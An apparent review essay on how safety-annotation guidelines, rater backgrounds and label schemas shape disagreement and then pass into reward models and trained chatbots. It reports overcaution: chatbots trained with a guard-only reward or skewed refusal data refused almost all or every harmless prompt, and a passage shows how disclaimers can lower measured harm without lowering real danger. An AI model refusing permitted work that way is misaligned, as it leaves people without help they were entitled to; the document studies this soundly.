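*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view of what counts as harmful, which annotators apply even if they disagree with it. A company needs this kind to enforce a content policy. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, which a researcher needs in order to learn what people find hateful. Röttger et al. argue that most datasets fall between the two,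 so their labels don't consistently reflect one policy or provide an interpretable record of the range of opinion.

The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also determines how to interpret a low kappa. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect a real difference of belief, which kappa can't distinguish from carelessness.

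To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
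| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because the assignment was random, the instructions caused the difference. The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, and these two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Annotators who get only a category name and a one-sentence explanation probably fall back on their own views.

Each group's agreement and kappa can also be used to estimate how often it used each label, because together they determine the agreement expected by chance, which determines the shares of the two labels. The rarer label, presumably "hateful", made up about 20 percent of judgments in the first two groups and 17 percent in the third. Detailed guidelines greatly changed agreement but barely changed the overall rate, so a stable unsafe rate doesn't show that annotators agree on which items are unsafe.

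The experiment was limited to one harm and short texts. No guideline can cover every item, and Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

### Inferring each annotator's policy

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide disagreement into three sources. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, which calls for better training. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for a clearer one. Or annotators may hold different values, which calls for a discussion of whose views should count. A majority vote treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and values can be hard to tell apart, because anyone who clarifies a phrase such as "offensive language" has to favour somebody's reading of it.

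Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels:

1. GPT-4o reads texts from BeaverTails and lists the words and phrases relevant to safety. Merging similar ones leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. A program marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The marks record what the text mentions, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
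3. A simple model learns which concepts lead a particular annotator to answer "unsafe". One version adds up a weight for each concept, and another learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains both A and B". Both assume that a text is safe until some concept counts against it.
4. The researchers compare the models of two annotators and list the rules that only one of them has.

They first tried the method on five language models acting as annotators. Any two models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the BeaverTails items, which came from the drugs and weapons category. That is close to the rate for the dataset's human annotators, who disagreed on 18 percent of verdicts.

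The fitted models predicted the language models' labels with 71 to 83 percent accuracy on BeaverTails and 74 to 80 percent on a second dataset, although the abstract gives the figure as above 80 percent. They were wrong on at least 17 percent of the items, which is about how often two annotators disagree. A rule that appears in one annotator's model but not another's may therefore reflect a poor fit rather than a real difference in policy.

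Two further checks are more encouraging. In the first, Oesterling and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the rules unique to the weapons-safe run all concerned drugs, and those unique to the drugs-safe run all concerned weapons. In the second check, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that made them unsafe according to a fitted model. The annotator's new verdict matched the fitted model's prediction in most cases. However, some edits only added a disclaimer, which could change the verdict even if the model had identified the wrong concepts.

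Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters, using 350 conversations from DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters judged every conversation. They compared each rater's rules with rules learned from expert labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic. In the examples of all three patterns, the experts considered the responses safe.

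Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a failure to follow the task and the other two ambiguities in the policy, but the labels alone can't establish this. A rater who condemns a chatbot for changing the subject may have found the policy unclear, or may firmly believe that chatbots should challenge racist remarks. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. Their division of disagreements into error, ambiguity and values therefore depends on how they interpret the rules.

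### What the DICES ratings show about backgrounds

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the larger collection of 1,340 conversations that includes those 350. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a chatbot, and 60 to 104 raters from the United States and India judged the result. The researchers had removed 31 raters as unreliable, for example for repeatedly giving the same answer. This probably explains why they count 104 raters for the 350 conversations while Oesterling and colleagues count 123. If so, some of the misread instructions that Oesterling and colleagues found may come from raters excluded from the earlier analysis.

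The raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions per conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of safety policy. A single "unsafe" answer made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule magnifies small differences between raters, just as extra category checks increase a judge's false alarms. If there were 24 independent questions, a lenient rater who answered "unsafe" 1 percent of the time would call 21 percent of conversations unsafe, while a strict rater who answered "unsafe" 3 percent of the time would call 52 percent unsafe. Values or carelessness may cause the original two-point difference, but the schema widens it to about 30 points.

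In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36 percent called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that a history of racial violence explains the gap. A gap this wide would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. However, the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration, so it can't show how large such gaps usually are.

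For that they used multilevel models, which separate a rater's general strictness from the content of the conversation:

rating = baseline + rater effect + conversation effect + effects of race, gender, age and education.

Race and gender had no clear effect on their own, but differences appeared when the models included interactions between them. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while the model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this estimate may reflect a few individuals. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent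 about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

Models with these combinations predicted ratings about as well as models without them. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also found that demographics predicted little on the 350 conversations. Raters agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24), yet the demographic signal was weaker than in four other datasets, on offensiveness, politeness, toxicity and doctor-patient communication. Their system, which processes each rating according to the rater's demographics, did worse on DICES than a fine-tuned language model.

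This is evidence against the idea that safety disagreements mainly follow race, age or gender. It is much weaker evidence against the role of values, because two people of the same age and race can have very different politics or religious beliefs.

### The same raters, asked two questions

A later study of images shows more clearly how the question raters are asked affects the gap between groups. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge about 1,000 AI-generated images. Raters gave each image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful it was to themselves and one for how harmful it would be to other people. The table gives the average scores for four of the groups.

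| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The gap between Black and White raters is 0.43 points on the first question and 0.20 on the second. The gap between women and men shrinks from 0.23 to 0.09. The same people rated the same images, so the wording of the question accounts for more than half of each gap. If an instruction doesn't say whose harm counts, some raters may answer for themselves and others for the public, and their labels will then differ even if they share the same values.

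Raters who shared a single demographic trait agreed with each other little more than with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was about 1.1 for Black raters and close to 1 for every other group defined by a single trait. It reached 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z (the youngest age group), which an analysis by age or ethnicity alone would have missed.

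The study also compared these raters with experts trained on specific safety policies. For a quarter of the images, most experts answered "safe" while the diverse raters found the image unsafe. Disagreement was greatest for images involving bias. Better training in the same policy would make the experts more consistent with each other, but it wouldn't bring them closer to the public if the policy leaves out harms that people see.

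### Red-team labels in STAR

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. The instructions given to attackers and annotators shape the resulting labels. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 dialogues with a Google model. A program gave each attacker a random rule from a content policy, which the attacker tried to make the model break. For hate speech and stereotypes, the program also assigned a target group defined by race, gender or both.

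This random assignment keeps attackers from concentrating on the harms they know best. Attackers for Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset received more open-ended instructions. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of 3,767 of its dialogues by theme, and over half fell into three: help with malicious acts, sexually explicit or creative writing, and crime. They also cite the dataset as an example of high disagreement over whether an attack succeeded.

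In STAR, two annotators judged whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule in each dialogue, so they didn't have to choose among categories. They used a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings in writing. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations and gave another rating. Annotators could still reach opposite verdicts without triggering this arbitration, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart.

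To test the effect of matching, Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside the attacked group:

| Rule | Outside the group, rule broken | Inside the group, rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |
| Both | 39% | 45% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant on its own. The paper's text gives outsiders' combined figure as 30 percent, which would make the gap look more than twice as large. That can't be right if outsiders found 41 percent of dialogues in violation under each rule separately, and even the table's 39 percent is slightly too low. Another limitation is that members and outsiders mostly rated different dialogues, with only 17 percent rated by both groups.

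The annotators' written reasons support both explanations. Members of the attacked group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which suggests that experience changes what people notice or consider harmful. Other disputes came from gaps in the rules. Annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story could break a rule, and about who was to blame when an attacker tricked the chatbot into a harmful answer. Adding a sentence to the guidelines could settle either question. Overall agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for the binary verdict.

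### Agreement on the verdict and on the category

If vague category boundaries were the main problem, verdicts should be fairly consistent and categories should cause most of the trouble.

Annotators can be quite consistent in their safety verdicts. In *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi et al., 2026), two experts labeled 1,440 responses from Arabic language models under the MLCommons taxonomy. They agreed on 85.8 percent of the safety verdicts (kappa 0.71). They agreed more often, 90.8 percent of the time, on whether a response was a refusal, but the kappa was lower (0.67). The researchers deliberately included many responses that a guard model had flagged, and 42 percent of the final labels were "unsafe". Kappa would probably be lower in a sample with few unsafe responses.

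Each response kept the harm category of its prompt, so the two experts did not choose categories. A reviewer had confirmed the prompt categories earlier, and prompts with a rejected category went into "Others". The high agreement therefore does not show how consistently people would sort the responses into categories.

Agreement was much lower in Kim and colleagues' *DisaBench*, where verdicts on disability harms had an average kappa of 0.31, with individual pairs of annotators ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. Yet the same annotators agreed closely on which disability a prompt concerned, with an alpha of 0.86. A prompt's subject is easier to identify than a type of harm, but these results show that annotators can agree on the subject and still disagree on the verdict.

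Agreement also varied by type of harm. Kappa was only 0.09 for responses to prompts about pity and 0.18 for prompts about erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), while physical harm and stereotyping had the highest agreement. Kim and colleagues conclude that the low figures come from contested norms within the disability community, since annotators using the same guidelines agreed on clear-cut harms. But the same pattern would appear if the guidelines were precise about physical danger and vague about pity. The samples are also small, with 33 responses for pity and 30 for erasure.

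The annotators' typical harm scores for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order. They seem to have agreed about which harms are worse and differed about how much harm is too much. A single cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" turns that difference in strictness into conflicting verdicts. Kim and colleagues report that each annotator gave the highest scores to harms close to their own experience of disability, but this effect can't have been large, because the annotators' rankings were nearly identical.

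### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Röttger and colleagues randomised the instructions, and the DICES researchers recruited raters with varied backgrounds. A decisive experiment would do both. It would randomly give half the raters a short definition and the other half detailed guidelines, then ask every rater whether each response breaks the policy and whether they personally consider it harmful.

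Raters would also name the rule behind each policy verdict. Annotators usually don't record this, but the method in *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) stores the relevant guidelines with each label. Before starting, raters would complete a questionnaire about their moral and political beliefs, so that researchers needn't use race or age as a proxy for them. Raters would see some responses again a week later. For the personal question, they could select more than one answer (a response set), so that researchers don't mistake doubt for firm disagreement.

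| Cause of disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict their own earlier answers |
| Unclear rules | Raters cite different rules, and detailed guidelines bring their policy verdicts together |
| Different values | Raters agree on what the policy forbids, but their personal answers differ and follow their beliefs |
| Values affecting how raters apply the policy | Policy verdicts still follow beliefs under detailed guidelines |

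The experiment would need about 1,060 independent ratings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as the six points in STAR. Ratings by the same person or of the same response aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Researchers could also randomly vary the label schema. If unclear category boundaries cause the disagreement, agreement on the categories should change with the schema, while the raters' personal views of harm should stay about the same.

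## How label choices pass into reward models and trained systems

Annotators' verdicts also become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A labelling rule that shifts those scores can therefore change how the chatbot answers.

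### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. Annotators first labeled each question-answer pair under the BeaverTails rule, which counts a pair as safe only if no harm category applies. They then judged which of two responses to the same prompt was more harmful.

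Both labels enter the cost model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. If C(y) is the cost of a response and y₁ is the more harmful of the two, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the cost of the more harmful response rises above the other's. The last two terms contain the binary verdicts as signs, with s = +1 for an unsafe response and s = −1 for a safe one. They shrink when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs, so zero is the boundary.

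The harm categories don't appear in the cost model's loss, so a precedence rule that moved a response from violence to illegal activity would leave the model unchanged if the verdict and the comparison stayed the same. A rule that changed the verdict would flip a sign in the loss.

The chatbot then learns to maximise reward − λ × cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a set limit and falls while it is below. Because the limit applies to the average, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +8. Dai and colleagues used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

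After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. The comparisons mattered as well as the verdicts, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used a safety classifier's output as the cost.

### One contested response under two verdicts

For example, the explanation of how pickpockets distract their victims might currently have a cost of 0, and the other response in the pair, a refusal, a cost of −1. Annotators consider the explanation more harmful. The table shows how strongly each part of the loss pushes the explanation's cost up (+) or down (−).

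| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the refusal | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Verdict | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.77 | −0.23 |

Changing the label from safe to unsafe reverses one of the two pushes on the explanation's cost. If the refusal's cost stays at −1, the cost of an explanation labelled safe settles at −0.5, where the two pushes balance. If the explanation is labelled unsafe, both pushes raise its cost, and it keeps rising.

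This can change the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2 for the explanation and 0.5 for the refusal, with λ = 1. The refusal scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An explanation labelled safe scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the chatbot learns to explain. If it is labelled unsafe and the cost has reached +1, the explanation scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the chatbot learns to refuse.

The rule for combining raters' votes also affects what the cost model learns. Suppose 60 percent of raters call the explanation unsafe and the developers train on every vote. The verdict terms alone would then settle at a cost of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If 95 percent called it unsafe, they would settle at about 2.9. A majority vote produces the same "unsafe" label in both cases, so the cost model can't distinguish a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one.

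*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the comparison term because it raises the cost of the "less safe" response even when both responses are harmless. The paper gives examples of safe responses that the older cost model classified as unsafe. Costs of −2 and −1 would satisfy both the comparison and the verdicts, so the loss doesn't require this mistake. But near the boundary, the two kinds of term push a response's cost in opposite directions, as they do for the explanation labelled safe.

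### Severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

A cruel joke and a plan for mass poisoning both get a sign of +1. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which labels 265,000 question-answer pairs using 19 harm categories and three severity levels. People can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm requires government or professional intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The category limits the choice of level, since the guidelines give no severe examples for copyright and no minor ones for human trafficking.

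Annotators could tag several categories, but the guidelines let them ignore any whose harm was much less serious than the rest. For an answer that involved serious violence and a minor economic crime, they were supposed to tag only the violence. This rule works like a precedence rule inside a multi-label schema.

Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a moderation classifier. Its F1 score was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.67 for severe harm. Their cost model, however, uses only the +1 or −1 verdict. (The printed loss also omits the comparison term, although the text describes a pairwise loss.)

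The experiments don't show that severity labels change the trained chatbot. In one test, a chatbot trained on *PKU-SafeRLHF* beat its untrained version on harmlessness 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on BeaverTails. But the two datasets also differ in prompts, responses, categories and annotation process, and no experiment removed only the severity levels.

Severity may still have had an indirect influence. The researchers generated prompts at all three levels, and the guidelines suggest that the levels can guide comparisons between responses. The cost model's scores also closely followed people's safety grades, even though its loss contains no severity levels. The comparisons may already carry much of the information about severity, so adding the levels to the loss might change little.

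### Qwen3Guard as a reward

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on rewards computed from a guard model's labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two such rewards for Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe" and 0 otherwise, so a "controversial" answer gets the same reward as an unsafe one.

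The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score from another model:

- Unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer earns the helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower.
- A refusal earns the helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower.
- Any other response earns its helpfulness score.

The description doesn't make clear how answers labelled "controversial" are scored. If the first rule covers only the "unsafe" label, a controversial answer with a helpfulness score of 3 gets a reward of 3, which is more than the chatbot would get for refusing. If the rule covers everything not labelled "safe", the same answer gets −10, which is less than it would get for refusing.

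The table gives the results without written reasoning. The pattern with reasoning was similar.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Win rate on general requests | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |

The guard-only reward produced a chatbot that refused almost everything. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the report doesn't specify which prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all of them, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The hybrid reward avoided this problem and slightly improved the answers to general requests.

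These results measure the effect of the whole reward, not of the "controversial" label, because no two runs differed only in how they treated controversial responses. Counting such responses as safe or unsafe could also affect which prompts the chatbot trains on. The developers discarded prompts whose eight sample responses were all safe or all unsafe, so they would keep a prompt with five safe and three controversial responses only if they counted "controversial" as unsafe.

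### Rewards built from yes-or-no rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced the single verdict with many small questions. The OpenAI researchers wrote statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental", and a language model estimated the probability that each was true. The total reward was

helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

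where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The researchers chose weights that made the total reward rank synthetic responses in the order their policy required.

In this design, the category of the prompt affects the reward directly by determining whether the chatbot should comply, refuse firmly or decline with empathy. For example, the chatbot should refuse to write hateful text but comply with a request to classify it. In a version with weights set by hand, an ideal refusal earned +1 where the policy required one, and an unnecessary refusal earned −1/3. The researchers assigned prompts to these response types automatically. Human labels differed for 15 percent of the prompts assigned to "comply", so using them would have changed which rules applied to those prompts.

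Human evaluators found that 97.3 percent of the resulting chatbot's responses contained nothing unsafe, and that it answered 97.0 percent of the harmless prompts. For a chatbot trained on human safety labels, the figures were 100 and 84.7 percent. Training with the rules therefore produced a slightly less safe chatbot that refused far fewer harmless prompts. This compares two whole training methods, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from dividing the verdict into small questions.

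### Training on the same data under different label rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a label rule's effect on a trained chatbot. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed 85 percent of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings under five rules: keep every rating, take the majority, keep only unanimous ratings, take the first rating, or average them.

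Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. In a separate comparison, the five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22 percent more than a binary scale did. Both figures are relative differences between reductions, not percentage points.

The cause of the measured effects is uncertain because the rules also change the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 responses. Keeping only unanimous ratings leaves roughly 260 responses. The binary scale also drops neutral ratings. Drawing equally large samples under every rule could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the amount of data.

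The Qwen developers trained their 4-billion-parameter guard model, Qwen3Guard, with and without a third label, "controversial". On ToxicChat prompts, F1 was 71.1 without the label. With the label, it was 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. The label let users adapt the guard to a policy, but it didn't improve average F1 over seven sets of prompts when either mode was used throughout. The average was 85.8 without the label, 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode.

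*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two versions of an OpenAI model that differ only in their safety training. One learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The other received a reward of h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. Mild violations get intermediate values of s. For example, a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 earns 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 earned by a safe refusal that offers useful alternatives (h = 0.5, s = 1). If s could only be 0 or 1, the detailed answer would earn either 0 or 0.9.

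The version with graded rewards was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and about equally safe on the rest. Its remaining failures were less severe. But the two versions also differed in whether the request or the response was judged, and the new reward gave credit for helpful refusals. The evaluation returned to a binary schema, so graders had to label every borderline response safe or unsafe.

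### Safety categories in reward-model benchmarks

Developers often test a reward model before they train a chatbot with it. The safety part of *RewardBench* (2024) includes prompts that a chatbot should refuse and prompts that it should answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 450 safety prompts, each with four responses. The reward model must score the correct response highest, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Safety makes up 24 percent of the prompts but one-sixth of the final score, because that score is an unweighted average over six subjects.

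Malik and colleagues adapted their benchmark's safety categories from an earlier taxonomy and removed the most debatable ones, including subjective questions and requests that treat the chatbot as human. This avoids penalising a reward model for a defensible policy, but the benchmark doesn't measure how the model handles those cases. Leading models scored between 88 and 97 percent on safety.

Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as combining one response that doesn't comply with three that do. A reward model that always ranked refusals highest could therefore score very well, although training with it might make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. The earlier benchmark can detect this bias towards refusal because some of its prompts require an answer.

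The choice of training data affects the safety score. For five small base models, reward models trained on one preference dataset scored 5 to 9 points higher than those trained on another. The datasets differ in size and content as well as in their labels, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the label schema.

A reward model's measured safety also depends on the benchmark. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that the safety weaknesses of some reward models looked several times larger on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses RewardBench 2, but leaves out the questions with several correct answers.

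### When one schema trains and tests the system

If developers use the same schema to label the training data, train the guard model and score the benchmark, the benchmark can't reveal what the schema leaves out. Suppose a schema counts dangerous medical advice as safe if it comes with a disclaimer. Out of 100 answers, 20 contain dangerous advice and 15 of those have no disclaimer, so the measured unsafe rate is 15 percent. Training then teaches the chatbot to add disclaimers, and only one dangerous answer still lacks one. The measured rate drops to 1 percent, even though 20 answers are as dangerous as before.

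Parts of this loop are common in published work. Dai and colleagues trained a combined cost model on labels from all three rounds and used it to evaluate the chatbots those labels had helped to train. Its classifications matched human labels only 86 percent of the time, so it can't reliably measure a harm rate as low as 2.45 percent. That rate came from crowdworkers, whose labels check the cost model's errors but not the labelling policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains on the same kind of preference data and plots results scored by its own cost model, with zero as the limit for harm.

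The loop can also begin during annotation. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 suggested labels to the annotators and later did the first quality check of their work. An error that annotators accepted from GPT-4 could easily pass that check, although people also inspected a sample.

Other developers have tried to avoid this loop. The Qwen team trained chatbots with Qwen3Guard but used two different models to judge their safety. The first judge was also a Qwen model, and other Qwen models had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The second, WildGuard, came from outside the Qwen family and rated the chatbot trained with the hybrid reward 11.6 points safer than the Qwen judge did.

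Mu and colleagues provide the best data for checking whether a shared schema inflates the result. They used three judges to score responses to unsafe prompts: the statements used in training, OpenAI's own moderation model, and Meta's Llama Guard 2. The table shows the percentage of responses that each judge rated safe.

| Judge | Trained for helpfulness only | With human safety labels | With rule-based rewards |
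|---|---|---|---|
| Training statements | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| OpenAI moderation model | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

Rule-based rewards improved safety by 27 points when scored with the training statements, but by only 10 when scored with Llama Guard 2. Circular scoring doesn't seem to explain this difference, because the chatbot trained on human labels shows a similar one, with gains of 30 and 13 points. The scores differ mainly because Llama Guard 2 classified fewer of the original chatbot's responses as unsafe. All three judges also rated the rule-trained chatbot 3 to 4 points below the one trained on human labels, so the training statements didn't noticeably favour it.

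### Do small label differences wash out?

Many labelling differences probably disappear during training, because random mistakes partly cancel out. If annotators flip 10 percent of verdicts at random, the verdict terms in the Safe RLHF loss are minimized at a cost of about +2.2 for unsafe responses and −2.2 for safe ones, so the boundary stays at zero. A labelling rule doesn't cancel out, because it affects every response of a certain kind in the same direction.

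Differences between reward models may also matter less than their test scores suggest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can work badly if it comes from a different model family than the chatbot it is used to train. Factors like these could hide the effect of a few disputed labels.

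Later training can also override earlier labels. When Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, unnecessary refusals fell by about 10 percentage points, compared with 16 points for a reward model trained on newer human labels. The added rewards explicitly penalised unnecessary refusals, so the old preferences didn't fade by themselves.

Mu and colleagues also report the clearest evidence that the effects of label choices can persist through training. Human safety labels made up only 1 percent of their reward model's training data, but the first chatbot trained with that model refused every harmless prompt in the test. The annotators' instructions hadn't specified how often to include a bad refusal among the responses to harmless prompts, and only a third of those prompts had one. The data therefore contained three times as many examples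 of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal and retraining the reward model.
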